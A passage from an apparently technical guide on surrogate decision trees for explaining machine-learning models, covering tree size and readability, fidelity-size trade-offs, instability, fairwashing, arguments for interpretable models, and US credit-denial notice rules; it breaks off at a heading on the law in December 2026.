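None of these experiments found a size at which readers stop understanding a tree. Piltaver and colleagues' largest tree had 11 leaves, and on average participants didn't rate any of the trees as difficult. For people with some technical training, about a dozen leaves seems safe when the task is to follow one path. The default limit of four leaves in the R tool TreeSurrogate looks stricter than such readers need. A dozen may be too many for tasks that involve more of the tree, since more than a quarter of the answers about unusual properties were wrong with trees of this size. Bastani and colleagues' 16-leaf tree is the largest here with reported test scores, and a majority of the machine-learning students answered each question correctly.

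Evidence on larger trees is thin. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents an interactive display in which users can collapse branches and see each leaf's fidelity. For a neural network trained on credit data, a tree with 101 nodes reached 94.2% fidelity and one with 325 nodes reached 100%. Five people with extensive machine-learning experience tried the display on the credit data. Two studied it for almost an hour and drew many conclusions about how the features related to the model's classifications. This suggests that a specialist with time and good software can learn something from a tree far too large to print on a page. But the user study didn't compare tree sizes or score the users' conclusions.

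The studies disagree about whether smaller is always better. In Liedeker and colleagues' experiment, 280 people recruited online rated explanations of a credit-risk model that mentioned one, two or three features. More than 80% of the ratings called explanations with two or three features understandable, compared with less than 75% for a single feature. The share that found the detail sufficient was about 35% for one feature, 50% for two and 60% for three. The best number of features depended on the wording. Plain statements of the form "because X, the prediction is P", which resemble a path through a tree, became more understandable with each added feature, while complicated what-if statements became less understandable.

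These ratings don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which size made tasks harder. Liedeker and colleagues asked people what they thought of an explanation, not whether they could use it, and an explanation with three features is still very short. An applicant may reasonably feel that one reason is too little to justify a refusal and still struggle to follow a path with seven tests.

Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models are sometimes more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that more complex models tend to be harder to understand. Tables worked better than trees for business students, but trees worked better than a rule list for machine-learning students. No experiment covered here tested all three formats on both groups.

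A more direct approach is to measure understanding in the people who will use the tree. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further testing. They found that comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree, and trained a model to predict how well people would understand a given tree. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, this approach significantly improved people's understanding and their classifications.

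## Choosing the size

The right number of leaves may differ from one model to another. To choose it, an analyst has to plot a fidelity–size curve, which compares smaller and larger trees for the same model.

### Drawing the curve

The analyst grows trees of increasing size on one set of inputs and measures the fidelity of each on a second set. Best-first growth, as in TREPAN, produces the whole series in a single run. An exact solver has to search again for each size, but a greedy program may miss the best tree, so the fidelity it reaches at a given size can be lower than the best possible.

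The curve of fidelity against size starts at the one-leaf tree. A lender should draw a second curve for denials alone, because overall fidelity can level off while the tree still misses many denials. After picking a size, the analyst measures the chosen tree's fidelity on a third set of data.

### Three rules for picking a point

One rule is to set a size limit and take the most faithful tree within it. This suits a known audience, such as technically trained readers who can manage about a dozen leaves, but the resulting tree may be unfaithful. Another rule is to set a minimum fidelity and take the smallest tree that reaches it, though that tree may be too large to read. Di Castro and Bertini's display follows the second rule, letting the user move a slider to the desired fidelity and then cutting the tree to match.

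The third rule minimises disagreement plus λ times the number of leaves, without setting either limit. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe choosing between these rules as a choice between constraints and penalties that depends on what the user needs.

The model with the diagonal boundary shows how the penalty works, because its best tree with $L$ leaves disagrees with it on $1/(2L)$ of inputs. The analyst minimises

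$$J(L)=\frac{1}{2L}+\lambda L.$$

The slope of $J$ is $-1/(2L^2)+\lambda$, which is zero at

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\lambda}}.$$

With λ = 0.005, the best size is √100 = 10 leaves, and fidelity is 95%. With λ = 0.0002, the best size is √2,500 = 50 leaves, and fidelity is 99%. So the penalty per leaf has to fall by a factor of 25 for the best tree to have five times as many leaves.

λ is the share of all inputs that one more leaf must bring into agreement with the model to be worth reading. At λ = 0.005, a leaf must correct 5 inputs in 1,000. The tenth leaf on the diagonal corrects 5.6 and an eleventh would correct only 4.5, so the tree stops at ten. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes λ similarly for trees that predict real outcomes, where a greedy program splits a node only if overall accuracy rises by more than λ. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) uses λ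 = 0.005 for example trees that are also fitted for accuracy, on census and bank data. Few readers could name a value for λ, but a lender can probably say how many applicants in 10,000 an extra rule should cover.

The penalty counts all disagreements equally, which is a problem when one class is rare. With 10,000 applicants and λ = 0.005, an added leaf must correct 50 disagreements to be kept. If the model denies 800 applicants, a leaf that captures 40 more denials is dropped, although it covers 5% of all denials. A lender who needs to explain denials can give each missed denial extra weight.

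The rules can also lead to different trees. If the classifier computes the parity of two yes/no features, and all four combinations are equally common, the best trees with one, two, three and four leaves have fidelities of 50%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A limit of three leaves gives the 75% tree, but the penalty never does, because the four-leaf tree scores best when λ is below 1/6 and the one-leaf tree scores best when λ is above it.

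### Where measured curves flatten

Di Castro and Bertini measured trees of several sizes for models trained on FICO credit data. They reported size in nodes, which are converted to leaves below. A tree with two-way splits and $N$ nodes has $(N+1)/2$ leaves.

| Model | Depth limit 6 | Depth limit 8 | Depth limit 10 | No disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 56 leaves, 94.0% | 118 leaves, 97.6% | 169 leaves, 99.6% | 177 leaves, 100% |
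| Linear discriminant | 57 leaves, 95.4% | 111 leaves, 98.8% | 130 leaves, 99.8% | 136 leaves, 100% |
| Neural network | 51 leaves, 94.2% | 102 leaves, 97.7% | 146 leaves, 99.3% | 163 leaves, 100% |

Between the first two columns, each extra leaf adds only 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points of fidelity, so λ would have to be below about 0.0007 to justify the larger trees. After that, the gain per leaf shrinks slowly to between 0.03 and 0.05 points, and the curves have no obvious bend. Any steep part must lie below 50 leaves, where trees are small enough for people to read, but the table does not cover that range.

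The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because Di Castro and Bertini's program measures fidelity on the same predictions it uses to fit the tree. A tree can also be the wrong kind of surrogate. The linear discriminant is a single formula that compares a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, but the tree needs 136 leaves to imitate it.

The curve of fidelity against size differs a great deal between data sets. Across five kinds of model, the trees needed an average of about 7 leaves to reach maximum fidelity on iris flower data, 17 on cancer data and 160 on demographic data. For a toy model with two features, Poyiadzi and colleagues reached 92% fidelity with seven leaves, measured on an even grid of points.

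A tree's usefulness may level off before its fidelity does. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) uses surrogate trees to search for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to alter the outcome. Raising the maximum depth from 6 to 10 improved the average score only from 74.10 to 73.82, where lower is better, and increased the running time from 55 to 64 seconds. The limit of 10 mattered little, since the trees' average depth was only 5.71.

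### Covering fewer inputs

If no surrogate on the curve is good enough, the analyst can try one that covers fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage as a third quantity alongside fidelity and size. They drew a circle around one case, fitted surrogates to 2,000 random points inside it and repeated this with smaller circles. As the circles shrank, trees without a size limit needed fewer splits to match the model well. When two surrogates have equal size and fidelity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one that covers more cases.

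Covering a smaller region makes a tree more accurate when the region leaves out bends in the boundary, or contains no boundary at all, in which case one leaf is enough. But a small square centred on the diagonal boundary is divided in the same way as a large one, so a ten-leaf tree still gets 5% of its inputs wrong.

The content of the explanation can also depend on the region. In one of Poyiadzi and colleagues' experiments with a linear surrogate, a feature counted in favour of a class in the widest region and against it in narrower ones. They recommend looking at a range of regions instead of trusting just one.

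A regional surrogate covers a group of cases. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) groups intensive-care patients by a score for organ failure and gives each group its own small tree. It argues that one tree for all patients would either lose detail or become very large. Three regional trees with eight leaves each, plus the tests that sort patients into groups, amount to one tree with 24 leaves. Regional trees therefore leave less to read for a doctor with one patient, who needs only one of the three, but not for an auditor, who has to read them all.

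*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the conditions under which a local tree can match a model perfectly. The method describes an input by $d$ yes/no concepts, such as whether each of eight segments of a photo is visible or blacked out, and fits one tree to the model's probabilities for several classes. For full fidelity, every combination of concepts must correspond to exactly one input, and the tree must have a separate leaf for each of the $2^d$ combinations, which means 256 leaves for eight segments. Such a tree is effectively a lookup table, and Sokol and Flach expect people to ask it what-if questions rather than read all of it. On ImageNet photos, the average squared error for the model's top class was 0.037 with LIME, 0.006 with a smaller tree and zero with the complete tree.

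Tabular data does not meet the first condition, because many different incomes fit the concept "in the same income band as this applicant". On a wine data set, the complete tree had an error of 0.007, compared with 0.029 for LIME. Another version of the method gives each leaf the model's output for a single representative input. It worked well on photos, but its error on the wine data was 0.554.

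### Richer leaves

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested four programs that grow model-based trees, here with a linear formula in every leaf. In one simulation, the models to be explained had learned

$$f(x)=x_1+4x_2+3x_2x_3,$$

with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of $x_2$ depends on $x_3$, which a single linear formula can't express. A tree can cut $x_3$ into bands and fit a separate formula in each. With $k$ equal bands, the leftover variation gives

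$$R^2=1-\frac{0.15}{k^2}.$$

This formula predicts an R² of 0.963 for 2 leaves and 0.999 for 16, almost exactly what Herbinger and colleagues measured when the model was a regression with the correct terms. An ordinary tree with 2 constant leaves could reach only 0.60. When the model was XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, the program SLIM averaged an R² of 0.963 on test data with about 2 leaves, 0.981 with 7 and 0.991 with 14, so most of the benefit came from the first split.

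Each leaf takes more effort to read because it contains a linear model, which here has four numbers, an intercept and three slopes. With 30 features it would have 31, unless the program drops the weak ones. Tree size can also vary widely between repetitions. SLIM splits a node only if the error falls by a set fraction, and with that fraction at 10%, its trees for XGBoost had from 2 to 14 leaves over 100 repetitions.

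Linear leaves work best when the model treats distinct groups differently. In a second simulation, four groups had different slopes for one feature, and the programs SLIM and GUIDE always found a four-leaf tree for XGBoost at the setting shown. Two other programs, MOB and CTree, split on the wrong feature, needed many more leaves and were less faithful. When effects change gradually, all four programs need many leaves for a close match, and Herbinger and colleagues advise considering a different kind of surrogate. Loibl (2023), in *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, found on life insurance data that the programs' results became more alike as the trees grew deeper, so the choice of program matters most for trees small enough to read.

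### Richer splits

TREPAN's m-of-n splits may mix unrelated features. Renard and colleagues' concept trees allow only related features in the same split, such as several measures of the labour market. An economist can then read the split as a statement about one topic.

Renard and colleagues' results don't show whether grouping features reduces fidelity. With up to three conditions per split, fidelity was 76% for groups defined by experts, 75% for groups based on correlation and 72% for plain TREPAN. With one condition per split, grouping should make no difference, because the best feature across all groups is also the best feature overall. Yet the three versions scored 65%, 71% and 74% respectively. If chance alone can produce that nine-point gap, the four-point gap with three conditions is little evidence that grouping affects fidelity. The case for concept trees rests on readability, which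 the paper left to expert judgement.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree around one case and convert it into a small neural network with the same splits. They replace each yes/no test with a gradual transition and adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together to match the model better. On each of eight data sets, the neural decision trees had a higher local R² than ordinary trees, with increases from 0.890 to 0.960 on California house prices and from 0.440 to 0.577 on handwritten digits. On house prices in Ames, though, plain linear LIME scored 0.865 and the neural decision tree only 0.713.

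The method takes more computation, and its explanations vary more between runs. On the digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same case fell from 0.961 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation can help uncover a more faithful explanation, but a refused applicant who got different reasons on different days would be unlikely to see that as a benefit.

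They also say that a reader can still follow a path from the top to a leaf. However, several leaves contribute to each prediction, so that path no longer explains it exactly. At their starting settings, a feature value 0.1 above a threshold gives an output of about 0.1, where an ordinary split would give 1. The higher R² is for the softened tree and doesn't measure the fidelity of the yes/no rules a person would read from it.

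### Training the model to suit a small tree

All these methods take the model as fixed. A developer who is still training it has another option, because many networks can predict about equally well and some of them are easier to imitate with a tree. Tree regularization, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, steers training towards those networks. The developer chooses the network's weights $W$ to minimise

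$$\sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y_n(W)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where the first term measures prediction errors and $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length of a surrogate tree. To compute it, the program records the network's yes/no predictions on the training data, fits and prunes a tree, and counts how many tests an average case goes through. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the number of nodes because a tree may need a few long paths for unusual cases and still be quick to use for most.

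Networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whichever direction lowers the total. That doesn't work directly with $\Omega$, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally changes its shape abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly, so the main network can learn from it. The second network learns from examples of weights and their true path lengths, some collected during training and others random.

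Wu and colleagues tested tree regularization on networks that make hourly predictions for intensive-care patients with sepsis, using 11,786 patients' records. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Among networks whose trees had average paths of 2 to 10 tests, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 over standard penalties on the weights. On data from 53,236 patients with HIV, it raised AUC for predicting a dangerously low immune cell count by 0.03 to 0.15 at average path lengths of 10 to 15. For predicting which patients would have trouble taking their drugs regularly, the gain was 0.03 to 0.05 at average path lengths of 19 to 25, and every method did poorly with shorter paths.

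These gains are in the network's accuracy for a given length of explanation. The fidelity of the trees ranged from 81% to 93% on the medical tasks, so the penalty makes a network easier to imitate but doesn't guarantee a close match. The tree for deaths in hospital had the lowest fidelity. It puzzled a sepsis specialist because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about what the network had learned, but the tree and the network disagree on nearly one prediction in five, so the odd rule could also come from the tree.

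They regard paths of up to 25 tests as short enough to work through by hand, though that is much longer than anything in the experiments with readers. The method adds little computing time if the second network is retrained only every 25 passes through the data. On a speech task, a pass then took about 2,190 seconds on average, compared with 2,116 for a standard penalty, while a pass that included retraining took 3,977. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) points out that larger networks are harder to handle because the second network takes every weight of the first as an input. The main restriction is that only the developer can use the method, since an outside auditor has to explain the model as it is.

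### Signs of a wrong choice

A tree is probably too large if some leaves contain very few cases. Wu and colleagues required at least 5 training cases per leaf, and Herbinger and colleagues required at least 50 per node. If a leaf agrees with the model on all 5 fresh test cases, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 50 test cases, the upper limit is 6%.

A surrogate tree is too large if its last few splits don't improve fidelity on held-out data. Suppose an extra split fixes 8 mismatches with the classifier in 1,000 test cases but introduces 3 new ones. Fidelity rises by half a point, but a split with no real benefit would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, 23% of the time. The analyst should leave the split out or collect more test cases. Comparing fidelity curves from different methods requires the same kind of test data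 for each. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, plots a linear surrogate called FLEX against decision trees, but scores FLEX on the cases used to fit it and the trees on held-out cases. White acknowledges this difference, which favours FLEX.

The opposite mistake is to stop adding leaves while fidelity is still climbing, often because the tree has to fit on a page or the software has a low default size limit. On the diagonal, a tree with four leaves has a fidelity of 87.5%. A fifth leaf would add 2.5 points, so the tree would match the classifier on 25 more of every 1,000 inputs. Stopping at four makes sense only if that gain doesn't justify one more leaf.

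## How a tree that matches the model can still mislead

A small tree with a fidelity of 99.9% can still give the wrong reasons for a model's decisions. Fidelity measures how often the tree's answers match the model's, and two classifiers can reach the same answers from different features. Bastani and colleagues justify surrogate trees by assuming that a good approximation "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", but matching answers don't guarantee this.

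### Income and rent

Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants who earn less than $40,000 a year and approves the rest. In the lender's city, nearly every applicant spends about 30% of their income on rent, so someone who earns $40,000 typically pays $1,000 a month. A tree that refuses everyone who pays less than $1,000 a month in rent gives the same answer as the model for 999 applicants in 1,000.

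A program given both features could easily choose the wrong one. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of the exceptions. In such a sample, a split on rent separates refusals from approvals as perfectly as a split on income, and the program may use whichever column comes first.

Then the lender opens a branch in a cheaper city, where people spend only 20% of their income on rent. A rent of 1,000 dollars there corresponds to an income of 60,000, so the tree refuses applicants who earn between 40,000 and 60,000 dollars, while the model approves them. If 30% of the new branch's applicants fall in that range, the tree's fidelity at that branch is 70%.

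In the first city, the tree matched the model's decisions but used rent where the model used income. A refused applicant who read the tree would wrongly conclude that moving to a more expensive flat would help. An analyst can find the mistake by querying the model with altered copies of real applications. Changing the rent alone never changes the model's decision, but changing the income alone can. Such copies are often unrealistic, but only inputs in which rent and income vary separately can show which one the model uses.

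Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity without using any of the model's features. Their proof uses two perfectly correlated features, much like income and rent. They also considered what happens when a surrogate must leave out a feature that the model does use, such as race. Three quantities matter:

- $d$, the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted surrogate
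- $r$, the disagreement between the model and the closest model that doesn't use race
- $a$, the extra disagreement from also keeping race out of a surrogate for that second model

Some surrogate that does not use race then disagrees with the original model on at most $d+2r+a$ of inputs. If $d$ is 2%, $r$ is 1% and $a$ is 0.5%, the limit is 4.5%, so the surrogate has a fidelity of at least 95.5% without using race. The value of $r$ is small whenever other features, such as a postcode, nearly determine race.

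A surrogate can also do the opposite and include a feature that the model ignores. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to the score, found that the surrogate depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. A linear surrogate can't reproduce a curved effect of age, so it may put weight on race, which is correlated with age, to compensate.

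### Different samples, different trees

A second sample of 1,000 applicants might include one of the exceptions, and the program would then split on income instead of rent. The two trees would give different explanations of the same model, even though both have a fidelity of at least 99.9%.

Bastani and colleagues measured this kind of instability on their diabetes forest. They grew ten trees with their own method and ten with the born-again method, compared every pair, and counted how many corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples, the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the shares were 0.67 and 0.25, so even the more stable method produced trees that differed at a third of their nodes. The measure is strict, because a different split near the top tends to change everything below it.

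Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, devised a test for how many queries a stable split needs. The program estimates the impurity left by each candidate split from $n$ queries. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between the best split and a rival, and $s/\sqrt{n}$ for the standard error of that gap. A fresh set of queries would give its own estimate, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s/\sqrt{n}$. The best split would therefore win again with a probability of about $1-\alpha$ or more if

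$$\Delta > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n>\frac{2z_\alpha^2 s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha=10\%$. With several rivals, the program adds up the probabilities that each of them would win and keeps querying until the sum falls below $\alpha$.

The gap is squared in the denominator, so telling two close splits apart takes many queries. If $s$ is 0.5, a gap of 0.01 needs about 8,200 queries and a gap of 0.001 needs about 820,000. A program has to cap the number of queries, because two practically equivalent splits would otherwise keep it querying indefinitely.

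Zhou and Hooker tried the test on a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 patients. They grew 100 trees for the same forest, with up to a million queries per split. Of these trees, 92 had the same splits in their top four layers, and 68 shared the most common structure when the trees went one layer deeper. A lower cap of 100,000 queries made the trees less stable, but they agreed with the forest on about 90% of cases under either cap, so an analyst who looked only at fidelity would not have noticed the difference.

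Smaller samples can give far less stable trees. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained one forest on breast cancer data and fitted 100 trees of depth 3 to it, each on 1,000 generated inputs. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same feature at every split, even if the thresholds differed. Even so, the most common tree appeared only 11 times. Some trees split first on the radius of the cell nuclei and others on their perimeter, which are two measurements of the same thing if a nucleus is roughly round.

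Their remedy applies the same kind of test to whole trees instead of single splits, and generates up to 100,000 inputs. With this method, the most common tree appeared in 94 of 100 runs. The older split-by-split method did not produce a stable tree on these data, perhaps because each choice of split depends on the earlier ones.

Stabilising a tree keeps its splits from depending on which sample happened to be drawn, but it doesn't show whether the model uses radius or perimeter. If the tree splits on radius rather than perimeter 94 times out of 100, a split on radius imitates the forest slightly better, but the forest may still rely on both. These methods also don't show how the tree would change if the developer retrained the forest on other patients.

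### What one tree out of many can tell

Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with nearly equal performance, and it applies to surrogates too. On the six-loan table from the start, the three-leaf tree has perfect fidelity with any income threshold between 36,000 and 47,000 dollars. For an applicant who earns 42,000 dollars and has no debt, some of these trees predict "approve" and others predict "refuse".

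A single faithful tree is therefore weak evidence for any particular split in it. The analyst can fit trees to many samples, keep those whose fidelity is within, for example, half a point of the best, and see what they have in common. The most common trees for the breast cancer forest all use the size of the nuclei and the dents in their outlines, which suggests that the forest relies on both, but they don't support the claim that radius matters more than perimeter.

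Even if every surrogate tree splits on the same feature, the model may not use it. If the model used income but the data contained rents and no incomes, every tree would split on rent. Changing one feature at a time and querying the model is a more direct test, provided the analyst can vary every feature the model receives.

### Surrogates that flatter the model

If many trees are equally faithful, a company can publish the one that makes its model look best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that surrogates can make an unfair model look much fairer than it is. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A forest that predicts who earns more than $50,000 had a gap of 0.13 between men and women, but they found a short surrogate rule list with a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. A forest that predicts reoffending had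 a racial gap of 0.17, and they found a rule list for it with a gap of 0.080 and a fidelity of 74.8%.

A one-leaf tree has a gap of zero and would probably match the income forest on around 80% of people, since about three quarters of them earn less than the cutoff. The rule list is better than that, but part of its apparent fairness may come from following the forest less closely.

Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for explanations of single decisions that would make the model look fair. They took 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction whose neighbourhoods in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For each woman, they found a rule list that matched the model's prediction for her and showed no gap among her neighbours. This standard is very easy to meet, since a rule that gives everybody an unfavourable prediction also meets it. An explanation that only has to match one decision can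 give almost any account of how the model treats other people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to four data sets and four kinds of model. Logistic regression surrogates could cut unfairness to less than half the model's while keeping fidelity above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit defaults. They did about as well on people outside the group used to fit them. Many also matched other kinds of model. For example, one that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity to expose such a surrogate, either on new cases or after the company updates its model.

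People respond to such explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Law students had said they most wanted race and gender left out and the other two features included. The researchers then showed 41 students either the rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

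| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. The difference appeared even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

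Letting users explore different explanations of a model can help. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this with six more participants, whose options included explanations organised by race and gender, and only one of the six trusted the model. They also suggest explanations based on causal effects, which would separate income from rent.

Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) propose computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range runs from very unfair to nearly fair, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. They found a wider range on the census data than on the reoffending data. They also suspect that fair-looking surrogates may have low fidelity in particular subgroups, which is another reason to report fidelity by subgroup. An auditor who can query the model can more simply compare the groups' rates in the model's own answers and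 use the tree only to look for causes.

Querying the model fails if the company gives auditors different answers from those it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the audit answers with a second source that is trusted but may be imperfect. Suppose the second source gets 5% of decisions wrong and the auditor compares 200. An honest company would produce an average of 10 mismatches, and 16 or more only 4% of the time. If the company falsified a tenth of its answers, the average would rise to 28, and the auditor would see at least 16 mismatches more than 99% of the time.

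### The case for a readable model from the start

Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque classifier with a separate explanation for high-stakes decisions if a readable model can do the job. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. Vidal and colleagues' exact trees for small forests are perfectly faithful surrogates, but they still support Rudin's conclusion, because a lender or hospital could use such a tree in place of the forest when it is small enough to read.

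An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the reader usually can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin adds that anyone looking for faults has two models to check, and proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Opaque models also tend to need more inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130. If each entry had a 1% chance of being mistyped, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

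The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the results and finding and correcting errors in the data.

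In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants and challenged researchers to predict defaults with a model they could explain. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes an entry whose team chose not to build an opaque model, since each of the 23 features was already meaningful. Their model scores groups of related features and then combines the scores. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), it has an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, the best among the several models compared. But the accuracy has a standard deviation of two points, which suggests that the model tied with others rather than beat them.

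Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) used the same data in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* and reported both the accuracy of several models and the fidelity of surrogate trees with a depth of at most 6.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity of its surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no depth limit | 73.1% | 79.0% |
| Random forest, depth at most 6 | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Boosted ensemble | 73.1% | 92.9% |
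| Single tree, depth at most 5 | 71.6% | none needed |
| Logistic regression | 71.5% | none needed |

A lender who replaced the first forest with the single tree would lose 1.5 points of accuracy, but one who kept the forest would be explaining it with a tree that gives the wrong answer for 21% of applicants. Rudin's advice looks right on these data. A lender who insisted on a forest could choose the second one, which is just as accurate and much easier to imitate.

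### Replies to Rudin

People who need an explanation often can't choose the model. Neither a defendant nor an outside researcher can replace COMPAS with three rules. Rudin concedes that companies profit from keeping models secret, and that those charging per prediction could lose their business to a simple rule. She sees policy as the only way around this. The FICO challenge entry speculates that even FICO might prefer a model with a "secret sauce". Until the law or the market changes, outsiders have to work with queries and surrogates.

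An imperfect surrogate can also be useful in an audit. If the auditor treats each split as a lead and checks it by querying the model, one false lead in ten does little harm. Bastani and colleagues used their tree for the diabetes forest this way and found a causal problem, which a physician confirmed. A refused applicant or a defendant usually can't check the splits, so Rudin's objection is stronger when the surrogate is the only explanation they get.

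Sometimes the surrogate can replace the model. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distinguish this use from explaining the model. If the tree makes the decisions, its path is the real reason for each one, even if chance helped to choose the splits. With their tree for the depression survey, a respondent answers at most five of the 88 questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. A clinic could use it as a quick first screen without claiming that it describes the forest.

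The remaining reply is that readable models are less accurate on some tasks. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* largely agrees with Rudin, noting that many real tasks have numerous models that perform almost equally well, so one can often pick a more transparent model without losing accuracy. But a readable model may not be among them, and the accuracy gap varies widely between data sets.

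On seven of the 13 tabular data sets in Haldar and colleagues' results, the better of logistic regression and a depth-5 tree came within two percentage points of the most accurate opaque model or did at least as well. On four others, including diabetes and bank marketing, it was 3 to 6 points behind. On the remaining two, its accuracy was much lower, at 53.5% against 67.1% for rating white wines and 51.8% against 66.6% for classifying eye movements. The median gap was 1.7 points.

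These gaps are rough estimates. Haldar and colleagues didn't tune their models, and opaque methods newer than 2023 may be more accurate. But they left out additive models like the one from the FICO challenge, which might have narrowed the gaps.

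## Explaining credit denials

A US lender must tell applicants why it denied them credit, even if it uses a model that nobody can interpret. The law requires those reasons to reflect the factors the lender's own system used. Each path in a surrogate tree is a short list of tests on an application, which could be read as reasons for a denial, but those tests can involve the wrong factors even when the tree predicts the denial correctly.

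### What a notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In this adverse action notice, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Falling short of the lender's internal standards or qualifying score is not a specific enough reason.

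The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

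The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so it doesn't need the thresholds that a tree provides. If the model rejects applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of income and the tree's threshold is 42%, a notice that lists debt is still accurate. But a notice that lists a factor the model never scored is inaccurate, even if the tree has high fidelity.

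A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds disclosures about outside information. When a consumer report contributes to a denial, the lender has to identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors don't count as reasons under ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. If the lender denied someone because of overdue debts in their credit history, the notice has to list the overdue debts, but the path through a surrogate tree that splits on a credit bureau's score may contain only that score.

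### The law in December 2026

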